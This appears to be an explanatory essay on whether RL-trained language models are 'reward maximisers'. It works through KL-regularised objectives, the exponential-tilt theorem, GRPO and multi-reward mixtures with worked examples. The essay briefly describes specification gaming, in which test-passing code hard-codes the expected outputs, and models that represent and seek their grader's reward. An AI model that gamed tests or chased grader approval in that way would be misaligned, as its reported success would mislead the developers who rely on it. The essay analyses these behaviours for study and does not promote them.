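# Can Trained Language Models Be Described as Maximisers of Weighted Rewards?

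## Language models, rewards and three meanings of "reward maximiser"

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of text. Companies that make chatbots and coding assistants train such a network further, partly with rewards. A person or a program scores what the model wrote, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring text more likely. People sometimes call the resulting model a "reward maximiser". That phrase can refer to any of three claims, and a person can accept one and reject the other two. The first is that the model's outputs fit a particular formula, the second is that training favoured whatever scored well, and the third is that the network itself represents an objective and acts to raise it.

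Suppose a user asks a coding model for a function, and the code counts as working if it passes a set of unit tests, which are short programs that run the function on known inputs and compare the results with the right answers. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the model can write only three programs. The first uses a loop and passes the tests. The second uses recursion, meaning that the function calls itself, and also passes. The third has a bug and fails.

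### From next tokens to whole outputs

The pieces of text are tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single characters. The network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The softmax raises *e* to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of all the results. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, and all other scores are low enough to ignore, their probabilities are about 73% and 27%.

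Whoever runs the model can first divide all the scores by a number called the temperature. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the gap between the two scores and moves the split to 88% and 12%. A temperature of 2 halves the gap and moves the split to 62% and 38%. Changing the temperature changes how probable the highest-scoring token is, but not the order of the tokens.

The log-odds of two probabilities, which are the logarithm of their ratio, recover the gap between the scores. For 73% against 27% the log-odds are 1, the difference between the scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the log-odds for the same scores are 2.

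The model writes an output by repeatedly drawing a token, appending it to the text and computing the next set of probabilities. The output's probability is the product of the probabilities of the tokens drawn at each step (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 make an output with a probability of 0.18. So a network that predicts one token at a time also assigns a probability to every complete program it could write. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) treats a language model as a map from a prompt to a distribution over complete responses. Real programs run to hundreds of tokens and have tiny probabilities, so each of the three programs here represents a very large family.

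### What each stage of training changes

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The algorithm adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its scores, to raise the probability of the token that came next in the training text. This produces a model that continues documents. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has also been through the later stages of training, answers the same prompt in two sentences.

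Supervised fine-tuning applies the same arithmetic to different data. Developers collect prompts with good answers attached, and the network learns to predict the answers. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose recipe became standard, needed only about 10,000 such examples, by Lambert's account. The network learns by imitation, and nobody scores its outputs. A coding model trained on the loop program as a demonstration becomes more likely to write that program, token by token.

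In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts. A grader scores each attempt as a whole, and the algorithm makes the better ones more probable and the worse ones less so. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, compares each attempt with others at the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the coding model writes ten programs, of which two pass (reward 1) and eight fail (reward 0). The average is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each passing program gets +2 and each failing one gets −0.5, whether it uses a loop or recursion. If all ten had failed, every reward would have equalled the average and the update would have been zero.

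*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a case of that last situation. A model's search queries were so malformed that every attempt failed the format check, and the reward stayed flat. After a short round of supervised fine-tuning on a few hundred well-formed examples, some attempts passed the check and the model could start learning, with no change to the reward function. Lambert reports that many teams, for the same reason, keep only the problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

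It is disputed how much reinforcement learning adds to what a model gained in pretraining. *What Broke & Why* compares reinforcement learning to a sculptor working on material from elsewhere. Lambert thinks this comparison is about right for light training but expects it to fit less well when developers use a lot of computing power for reinforcement learning.

Many runs also include a brake. The developers keep a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, the reference model, and charge the new model for moving away from it. The measure of distance is the KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler:

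$$D_{KL}(P \| Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

Here *P* is the new model's distribution over outputs *y*, and *Q* is the reference model's. Suppose the reference model gave 15% to the loop program, 5% to the recursive one and 80% to the bug, and that the new model gives them 67.5%, 22.5% and 10%. The KL divergence is then about 1.15, whereas it would be zero if nothing had changed. The training objective is the average reward minus beta times this divergence, so a larger beta keeps the model closer to its starting point and gives the reward less influence.

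The penalty is optional. Lambert notes that many developers of reasoning models removed it altogether as training runs grew longer and rewards became harder to exploit. *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the full objective, reward minus penalty, but sets the penalty's weight, beta, to zero.

### Where the reward comes from

In practice, a reward is a number that a grader assigns to an output. The grader may be a person, but people are slow and training requires many scores, so developers use either a learned reward model or a programmatic check.

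A learned reward model is usually a language model that its developers have converted to return a single score instead of next-token probabilities. They train it on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. The standard version, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, assumes that the probability of a judge preferring one answer to the other depends only on the gap between their scores. Adding 100 to every score would therefore change none of the predictions. The probability is again a softmax, this time over two options, so an answer that scores 1 point higher has a 73% predicted chance of being preferred. Training a language model against such scores is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

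Programmatic checks are cruder and harder to dispute. As *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes, they usually give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, as computed by a fixed procedure such as a suite of unit tests. The developers of the language model Mellum 2 used such checks because every prompt in their training set allowed an unambiguous one. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that a separate reward model would have added noise that could dominate the training signal. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes one stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards that covers search, office work, chat and safety as well as code and mathematics. However, many instructions have no single right answer to compare with, and *Soft-SVeRL* points out that a response may meet some requirements and miss others, which a 1 or 0 cannot express.

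Both kinds of grader measure a proxy for what the developers want. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) distinguishes the proxy reward, which training raises, from the ground-truth reward, which people care about but usually cannot compute. With learned reward models, the ground-truth reward tends to improve for a while and then get worse as optimisation continues and the proxy keeps rising. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls this over-optimisation. Unit tests are more robust, but a program that only lists the right outputs for the tested inputs would also pass them. This would be specification gaming, which means getting high reward through a solution nobody intended.

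Ordinarily, the reward determines how far and in which direction the network's parameters move during an update, but the network does not receive the reward as input. For this reason, Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, suggested replacing the word "reward", which has connotations of pleasure and desire, with "cognition-updater".

### Three claims in one phrase

Now suppose that a coding model passes its tests 90% of the time, up from 20% before its last round of training. Is it a reward maximiser? Here are two models with that same pass rate, beside the reference model:

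| | Loop (passes) | Recursion (passes) | Bug (fails) | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 15% | 5% | 80% | 0 |
| Model A | 67.5% | 22.5% | 10% | 1.15 |
| Model B | 89% | 1% | 10% | 1.36 |

**The claim about outputs** is that the model's probabilities fit the exponential tilt, which is the reference model's probabilities multiplied by the exponential of reward over beta and rescaled to add up to 1. This distribution maximises average reward minus beta times the KL divergence from the reference model. Model A fits it with a beta of about 0.28. Both passing programs earn the same reward, so their probabilities have both grown by a factor of 4.5 and the log-odds between them are still 1.1. Model B does not fit at any beta, because the log-odds between loop and recursion have gone from 1.1 to 4.5. It earns the same average reward as model A but has moved further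 from the reference model.

This verdict depends on fixing the reward in advance as pass or fail. Giving the loop extra points afterwards could make model B fit too. Even a perfect fit is only an as-if description, because it describes a table of probabilities without showing what computes them.

**The claim about training** is that an algorithm adjusted the parameters in directions that raised the reward. The table cannot show whether this happened. Model A could have come from reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, or from supervised fine-tuning if the people who wrote the demonstrations happened to prefer loops three to one and made a mistake one time in ten. In the second case, the outputs would fit the formula even though training used no reward.

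A model can get high scores from a grader through imitation alone. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, built a benchmark of 1,877 synthetic tasks in which a model must diagnose a failed training run and a program grades the answer. In their pilot, supervised fine-tuning on 1,200 demonstrations brought the score on the hard portion to 0.785, while fifteen steps of reinforcement learning with GRPO from the base model raised it only from 0.311 to 0.314. Fifteen steps is too few to show much about what reinforcement learning can do, but the supervised result does show that a high score is weak evidence that training on reward produced it.

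Model B could also have either history. It may have learned from demonstrators who preferred loops. Or the developers may have run reinforcement learning with beta at zero, where every mixture of passing programs earns the same reward and nothing in the objective keeps the recursive program in the mixture. If the model happened to sample more passing loops early on, training could then have shifted it permanently towards loops. In that case, training would have pushed the model towards reward, but its outputs would still not fit the formula.

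**The claim about the network** is that it internally represents an objective and acts to raise it. In the strongest version, the network is an explicit optimiser, meaning that it internally compares candidates against the objective and chooses based on that comparison. Two networks could produce model A's probabilities on this task in different ways. One might rely on many coding habits, with no representation of tests or scores. The other might represent what the tests will check, work out which programs would pass, and choose among those in the original three-to-one ratio.

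The objective need not be the reward, either. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reserve the term reward-seeking for a model that represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They contrast such a model with one that follows its developers' intentions. As long as the unit tests reward exactly what the developers want, both models write the same code.

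Training a model for reward does not, by definition, settle which of these possibilities is true of it. Turner argues that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that reliably accompanies it. If the tests pass only when the code is correct, every update that favours passing also favours writing correct code, so a network that aims only at correct code, or that has only good habits, does as well as one that aims at the score. One contributor to a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, grants that some systems will not optimise for reward but thinks that smart reinforcement learning agents will.

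A network could also represent an objective without reward training. Text about tests, graders and exam marks is common on the internet, and a network trained only to predict text might represent "pass the tests" as a goal when a prompt mentions tests. It might also be bad at programming and still fail 80% of the time. So the claim about the network can be true or false of either model, A or B, with either training history, and none of these eight combinations is contradictory.

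## The exponential formula and where it comes from

The claim about outputs rests on a theorem that takes only a few lines to prove. Fix a prompt. Write $r(y)$ for the reward of output $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for the reference model's probability of producing it, and $\pi(y)$ for its probability under any distribution that training might reach. In this notation, the objective of average reward minus beta times KL divergence is

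$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Exactly one distribution over outputs makes $J$ as large as possible, and that distribution is the exponential tilt.

### The derivation

Writing out the KL divergence puts both terms under one sum:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[ r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \right]$$

Since $r(y)$ equals $\beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

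$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$ do not generally add up to 1. Let $Z$ be their sum, and divide by it to get a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

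Replacing the denominator with $Z\pi^*(y)$ and taking $Z$ out of the logarithm gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

$Z$ depends only on the reference model, the rewards and $\beta$, so the first term is the same for every $\pi$. The KL divergence in the second term is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise. So $\pi^*$ is the only optimum, and its score is $\beta \log Z$.

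*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) contains a short proof of this kind. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, reaches the same formula by calculus, setting the derivative of the objective to zero under the constraint that the probabilities add up to 1. The proof does not depend on where the reward comes from. For example, Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024) point out in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* that it does not need the Bradley–Terry model of preferences. Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, stress that the exponential form is a property of the objective, whichever algorithm developers use to pursue it.

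The formula is often easier to use as a statement about two outputs, *a* and *b*, because $Z$ cancels:

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)} + \frac{r(a) - r(b)}{\beta}$$

The log-odds between two outputs equal their log-odds under the reference model plus the difference in their rewards divided by beta. Adding 100 to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged, as does doubling both the rewards and beta. Two outputs with the same reward keep the probability ratio they had in the reference model.

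### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. When beta is 1, multiplying each probability by the exponential of its reward gives 0.600, 0.815 and 0.739. Their sum, $Z$, is 2.154, and dividing each number by $Z$ gives the new probabilities, 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. The table repeats the calculation for other values of beta.

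| | Output 1 (reward 0) | Output 2 (reward 1) | Output 3 (reward 2) | Average reward | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Beta = 10 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.002 |
| Beta = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| Beta = 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| Beta = 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

None of these distributions maximises reward alone. A model that did would always produce output 3 and earn an average reward of 2. At a beta of 1, however, its KL divergence of 2.30 would reduce its total score to −0.30, which is lower than both the untrained reference model's 0.50 and the tilt's 0.77.

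As beta grows, the tilt approaches the reference model. As beta shrinks towards zero, the tilt approaches a distribution that produces only the highest-reward output. If several outputs tie for the highest reward, this distribution divides the probability among them according to their proportions in the reference model. When beta is exactly zero, any mixture of the tied outputs is optimal, so a run with no penalty can produce model B.

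A tilt also cannot create an output that the reference model would never produce. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) argue in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* that a training method whose target is an exponential tilt of a frozen reference model can only keep or reweight the kinds of output that model already has. A softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, so for language models this limit is a matter of degree. If a good output starts with a probability of one in a billion and earns 1 point more reward than an output that starts at 0.6, beta has to fall below about 0.05 before the good output becomes more likely.

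The formula is exponential because the penalty is KL divergence. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) gives the solutions for a wider class of divergences, and most of them are not exponential. One alternative penalty takes the ratio of an output's new probability to its old one, squares its difference from 1, averages the result over the reference model and halves it. With that penalty, the three outputs get probabilities of 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25 at a beta of 1, and 0, 0.6 and 0.4 at a beta of 0.5. An exponential tilt could not reduce the worst output's probability to 0. Even if a model were trained perfectly with that penalty, its output probabilities would not fit the exponential formula for the same reward.

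### The Bayesian reading

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) read the same formula as an update of beliefs. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by the likelihood of the evidence if that possibility were true, then rescales the results to add up to 1. In their reading, the reference model is the prior, the exponential of reward over beta is the likelihood, and the tilt is the posterior.

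The likelihood becomes a real probability if each output has some chance of passing an imaginary test, and that chance equals the exponential of its reward. Rewards must then be zero or less, which is easy to arrange because adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the tilt. In the worked example, subtracting 2 gives rewards of −2, −1 and 0, and chances of passing of 14%, 37% and 100% at a beta of 1. If someone samples outputs from the reference model and keeps only those that pass, about 29% are kept, and they are split 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, exactly as in the tilt.

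Korbak and colleagues count this kind of filtering as one way to sample from a posterior, and training with a KL penalty as another. The filter helps show what a good fit to the formula means, because the system as a whole produces the distribution that best trades off reward against distance, even though nobody has changed the network or rewarded it.

They also make the stronger claim that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that maximising reward without a KL term degrades the model, whereas some methods that minimise a divergence work well and are not equivalent to reinforcement learning. They conclude that the combined method succeeds because it minimises a divergence. The claim that models degrade without a KL term looks weaker than it did in 2022, because Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models have since removed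 the term and still obtained capable models. I would not conclude that the term does nothing, since those runs stop long before reward reaches its maximum.

The reward is only sometimes evidence in the literal sense. If it is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, the posterior is the reference model conditioned on the text being inoffensive. But a reward model's score of 2 for a helpful answer is not the log-probability of anything in particular, and the developers choose beta, which sets how much the supposed evidence counts. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise describes a strong penalty as producing a modest update, and a weak one as amounting to near-certainty that the reward is true.

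### One token at a time

The theorem is about complete outputs, but a language model generates one token at a time. Sampling from the tilt this way requires each token's probability to depend on everything that could follow it.

Suppose that outputs 1 and 3 both begin with the word "The" and that output 2 begins with "A". The reference model starts with "The" 70% of the time. After "The", it goes on to output 1 six times out of seven and to output 3 once, so the average reward is only 0.29, even though a reward of 2 is possible. The correct number for comparing first words lies between these two. It is the soft value,

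$$V(s) = \beta \log \sum_c \pi_{\text{ref}}(c \mid s)\, e^{r(s,c)/\beta}$$

where $s$ is the text so far and $c$ runs over all the ways to complete it. At a beta of 1, the soft value is 0.65 after "The" and 1 after "A". The best next-token distribution is another exponential tilt, with soft values in place of rewards:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{V(s,a)/\beta}}{e^{V(s)/\beta}}$$

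This gives "The" a probability of 0.62. After "The", the model should choose output 3 with probability 0.55, so the overall probability of output 3 is 0.62 × 0.55 = 0.34, as before. If the model had used the average reward of 0.29 instead of the soft value, it would have started with "The" with a probability of only 0.53.

*Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) gives the general rule, called the soft Bellman equation, for computing the soft value of each state from the soft values of the states that can follow it. For text, the computation starts from finished outputs and works backwards. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, show that the same equation follows from the chain rule of probability. An energy-based model scores whole outputs and applies one softmax across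 all of them. Every such model has an exact token-by-token equivalent.

That equivalence assumes a network that can store any table of scores, however large. The number of operations needed to compute the table explicitly grows exponentially with the length of the output. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ continuations of ten tokens, so training has to approximate the soft values from comparatively few samples.

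Blondel and colleagues also show that, when the scores are imperfect, the KL divergence from the target is at most twice the maximum output length times the largest error in any token's score. For outputs of up to 500 tokens and a largest error of 0.01, the bound is 10, whereas the KL divergence between model A and its reference model was 1.15. The guarantee is therefore weak for long texts, although real errors may partly cancel. Their experiments used synthetic language models small enough that $Z$ could be computed exactly, and tested supervised learning rather than training on a reward.

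They describe a next-token model as able to look ahead if it learns the right scores. A network could have the right scores without simulating any continuations when it runs, just as a chess player can know that a position is good without calculating the moves that follow.

### Where training departs from the theorem

The rewritten objective also gives a trained model's shortfall from the optimum, which is beta times its KL divergence from the tilt. For pass-or-fail rewards, Tan and Hong find a simple expression for that divergence that uses only the target and current pass rates. In the coding example, the reference model passed 20% of the time, and the target pass rate at a beta of 0.28 was 90%. A model that had reached 50% would have a KL divergence of 0.51 from the target and a shortfall of 0.14.

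This result assumes that training follows the natural gradient, an idealised method that measures the size of each step by how much it changes the probabilities. Every model along that path is an exponential tilt, with a beta that falls as training continues, so stopping early would have the same effect as using a larger beta. Model B is off this path. It has exactly the target pass rate, but its KL divergence from model A, the true optimum, is 0.21.

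Practical algorithms do not follow this path exactly. Fan notes that PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, and GRPO optimise stand-ins for the objective and need not reach its optimum. One problem is the KL penalty, which the algorithm estimates from samples because computing the KL divergence exactly would mean summing over every possible output. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) found that the usual ways of estimating it often push the model in the wrong direction.

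They compared two estimators. One takes the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities of each sampled token, and the other adds a correction that makes the estimate less noisy. Both give the right KL divergence on average. Developers can subtract either one from the reward or add it to the loss, which the algorithm lowers by adjusting the network's parameters. Only one of these four combinations gives the right gradient on average, meaning the right direction for the adjustment.

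| Estimator | Where developers put it | Gradient right on average? | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log ratio | Reward | Yes | Stable |
| Log ratio | Loss | No, it averages zero | Unstable |
| Corrected log ratio | Reward | No | Collapsed |
| Corrected log ratio | Loss | No | Stable |

The runs trained the fairly small open models Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. When the log ratio is in the loss, the penalty has no effect on average at any beta, so a developer could set beta to 1 and still, in effect, train without a penalty. Llama became unstable at three of the four betas Shah and colleagues tried. The combination with the correct gradient also gave better results on mathematics and on college science questions outside the training data.

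The last row of the table is the version that GRPO made popular. Its runs were stable but moved toward a different optimum. If the three outputs in the worked example were single tokens, following the gradient that Shah and colleagues derive for this version would give them probabilities of 0.27, 0.25 and 0.48 for a beta of 1, instead of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. Output 2 would lose probability, even though its reward is twice the reference model's average.

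That calculation leaves out GRPO's division of rewards by the group's standard deviation. A group with two passes out of ten has a standard deviation of 0.4, and dividing by 0.4 has the same effect on the target as multiplying beta by 0.4. The standard deviation differs between prompts and changes as the model improves, so the theorem's beta does not have one fixed value throughout a run.

Some training runs have no explicit penalty, and for these the theorem does not give a unique distribution. The trained model may still stay fairly close to the reference model because training stops early, or because the algorithm limits each step, as PPO does. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping once the KL divergence reaches a chosen limit. It cites a finding that the penalty gave more proxy reward at the same KL divergence,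 but no more true reward.

### Loss of diversity

Training on rewards often narrows the range of a model's outputs. Wachi and colleagues cite evidence that RLHF reduces diversity considerably compared with supervised fine-tuning. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that algorithms like GRPO concentrate on a single solution once they find it and stop exploring alternatives.

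The theorem predicts some of this. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that, in common settings, the optimum is concentrated on few outputs. When beta is small, small differences in reward become large differences in probability. At a beta of 0.01, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 22,000. If two correct proofs earn the same reward but one is a thousand times as likely as the other in the reference model, a perfectly trained model will still produce it a thousand times as often.

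*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents collapse, in the sense that every output with a probability above zero in the reference model keeps a probability above zero. But that probability can be as low as one in a billion, in which case a user would never see the output. The proof is therefore compatible with the result about concentration, which matters more in practice. The later version of the first paper, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), proposes rescaling the rewards so that the target gives substantial probability to all the high-reward regions. This improved diversity in language models and in models that generate chemicals.

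Other losses of diversity do depart from the theorem, and they can be recognised by a change in the ratio between outputs with equal rewards. Ordinary gradient ascent, unlike the natural gradient, changes this ratio even without sampling noise. In the simplest case, where the algorithm adjusts one score per output, each score rises at a rate equal to the output's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. In the coding example, the average reward starts at 0.2, so the loop program's score initially rises at a rate of 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12 and the recursive program's at 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. Both programs are correct, but the loop program's score rises three times as fast because that program was already three times as common.

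*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the collapse to the average-reward part of the objective, which the KL term only counteracts. Li and colleagues instead attribute it to the direction of the KL divergence, which they describe as favouring one solution over a spread. I find the first explanation more convincing when rewards are equal, because the derivation minimises exactly that KL divergence and its optimum keeps every correct solution in its original proportion. A preference for one solution must then come from the training process, a network that cannot represent that optimum, or a missing or faulty penalty.

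The theorem does not explain base models, because pretraining involves no grader and no earlier model to stay close to. Someone can still choose a reference distribution and define a reward that accounts for the difference between it and the base model. But the definition guarantees that this reward will fit, so the fit is no evidence that the model was trained towards it.

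## Adding rewards together and changing their weights

Developers usually want several things from a model at once, so they commonly score each one separately and add up the scores. If the reward components are $r_1, \dots, r_m$ and their weights are $w_1, \dots, w_m$, the total reward is $\sum_i w_i r_i(y)$. The derivation of the exponential tilt works for any reward, including this one. Since the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, the optimum becomes

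$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \prod_{i=1}^m e^{w_i r_i(y)/\beta}$$

with one factor for each component.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to get rid of a wasp nest, and there are three possible answers. The first gives full instructions, including a dangerous shortcut, and scores 4 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness. The second is more cautious and scores 1 for each. The third is a refusal and scores −2 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness. The reference model gives them probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. With a weight of 0.5 on each component and a beta of 2, helpfulness multiplies the probability of the full instructions by 2.72 and harmlessness multiplies it by 0.61, so the combined factor is 1.65. For the cautious answer, each component contributes a factor of 1.28, so the combined factor is also 1.65. The refusal's combined factor is 1. After normalisation, the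 probabilities are 43%, 43% and 13%.

For two outputs *a* and *b*, the log-odds are

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)} + \sum_{i=1}^m \frac{w_i}{\beta}\left[ r_i(a) - r_i(b) \right]$$

The log-odds of the cautious answer over the full instructions are a linear function of the weights. The cautious answer scores 3 points higher on harmlessness, so adding 0.1 to the weight on harmlessness raises these log-odds by 0.15, whatever the weights were before.

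Each weight affects the trained model only through its ratio to beta. Weights of 0.5 with a beta of 2 produce the same model as weights of 1 with a beta of 4, so nobody could tell from the outputs which values were used. If a grader starts scoring helpfulness out of 100 instead of out of 10, the weight on helpfulness has to fall to a tenth of its value to leave the model unchanged. Two weights can therefore be meaningfully compared only if the scales of both components are known.

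### The reference model as a component

The reference model's probability is also a factor in the product, and it can have an exponent of its own. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, study the distribution

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\alpha}\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

which they call tempered and tilted. (Their own beta multiplies the reward, so it is 1 divided by the beta used here.) The ordinary tilt has an alpha of 1. Any other alpha has the same effect as adding a reward component equal to $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, with a weight of $\beta(\alpha - 1)$. How likely an output already was then counts as one more scored property.

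An alpha above 1 increases the relative differences between the reference model's output probabilities, and an alpha between 0 and 1 reduces them. Without any other reward, an alpha of 2 changes a split of 40%, 40% and 20% to 44%, 44% and 11%, while an alpha of 0.5 changes it to 37%, 37% and 26%. At 0 the reference model has no influence, and a negative alpha favours the outputs it makes unlikely. Alpha works like a temperature of 1/alpha applied to whole outputs. Applying that temperature to each token generally gives a different distribution, because the softmax rescales the probabilities separately at every step.

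Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino tested the formula on multiple-choice science questions with pictures. The model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, could answer only with a letter from A to E, so they could compute the distribution exactly. They paired it with an artificial grader whose error rate they set, and used 200 questions to find the alpha and reward weight that gave the most correct answers. On the remaining 4,041 questions, the model scored 63.4% when sampling and 66.1% when always giving its most likely answer. The best alpha was close to 0 with an accurate grader and larger with a mediocre one. When the grader was right less than about 40% of the time, roughly the rate for guessing, the best weight on its reward was negative, because its approval was then evidence that an answer was wrong.

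They also combined four small language models on school mathematics problems, using each model's average log-probability per token as one component of a weighted sum. One model wrote up to 200 candidate answers, and the weighted sum determined which to return. With Gemma-3-1B writing the candidates, fitted weights raised accuracy from 43.7% to 60.1%. With Phi-3.5-mini, the strongest model, they raised it only from 81.5% to 83.9%. The fitted weight on Qwen2-1.5B, one of the four models, ranged from −2.4 to 12.7 depending on which model wrote the candidates.

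The best weight for a component depends on its overlap with the others. In a simplified model with two possible answers, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino derive how accuracy grows with the number of equally good graders. If each grader is right 84% of the time and their errors are independent, ten graders together would be right 99.9% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, ten graders would reach only 91%. A weight chosen for accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how important a property is in itself.

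### What the sum predicts

Although a reward chosen afterwards can make the exponential formula fit almost any model, the weighted sum leads to a prediction that could turn out false. Suppose developers train several models from the same reference model with the same beta, each on one component, and that each model reaches its optimum:

$$\pi_i(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r_i(y)/\beta}$$

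Raising each model's probabilities to the power $w_i$ and multiplying them together gives

$$\prod_{i=1}^m \pi_i(y)^{w_i} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\sum_i w_i}\, e^{\sum_i w_i r_i(y)/\beta}$$

If the weights add up to 1, the right-hand side is exactly the tilt for the weighted sum. So we can work out what a model trained on any mixture of the rewards should do from the separately trained models, without knowing the rewards or fitting anything. Otherwise, the reference model has the wrong exponent, and multiplying by $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1 - \sum_i w_i}$ corrects it.

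In the wasp example with a beta of 2, the prediction for an equal mixture looks like this:

| | Full instructions | Cautious answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Trained on helpfulness | 80% | 18% | 2% |
| Trained on harmlessness | 11% | 49% | 40% |
| Predicted mixture (product) | 43% | 43% | 13% |
| Plain average of the two trained models | 46% | 33% | 21% |

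The last row is what a user would see if a coin toss decided which of the two models answered.

The prediction holds only with the KL penalty. *Conditional Language Policy* (Wang, Kidambi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three outputs. One reward scores them 1, 0 and 0.75, and the other scores them 0, 1 and 0.75. Without the penalty, a model trained on the first reward always produces output 1, and a model trained on the second always produces output 2. An equal mixture of the rewards favours output 3, but neither model ever produces it, so the best output for the mixture can't be worked out from their probabilities.

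Even a small penalty changes this. With a beta of 0.1 and a reference model that treats the outputs equally, each trained model produces output 3 about 8% of the time, and their product gives it 86%. But the 86% depends on very small probabilities being accurate. The second model should produce output 1 only about 4 times in 100,000. If its actual rate were a hundred times higher, the product would give output 3 only a little over half of the probability. *Conditional Language Policy* proves a bound with a similar implication, that mixing works despite training errors when the models give reasonable probability to each other's outputs but can fail badly otherwise.

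### Tests on trained models

Researchers can't multiply the probabilities of all possible texts, so they multiply next-token probabilities, which amounts to taking a weighted average of the models' token scores. This only approximates the product over whole outputs. Suppose two models both begin with "The" half the time and with "A" otherwise. After "A" they agree completely, but after "The" one model chooses the first of two continuations 90% of the time and the other chooses it 10% of the time. The product over whole outputs begins with "The" 37.5% of the time. The token-by-token version does so 50% of the time, because the later disagreement doesn't affect its first word.

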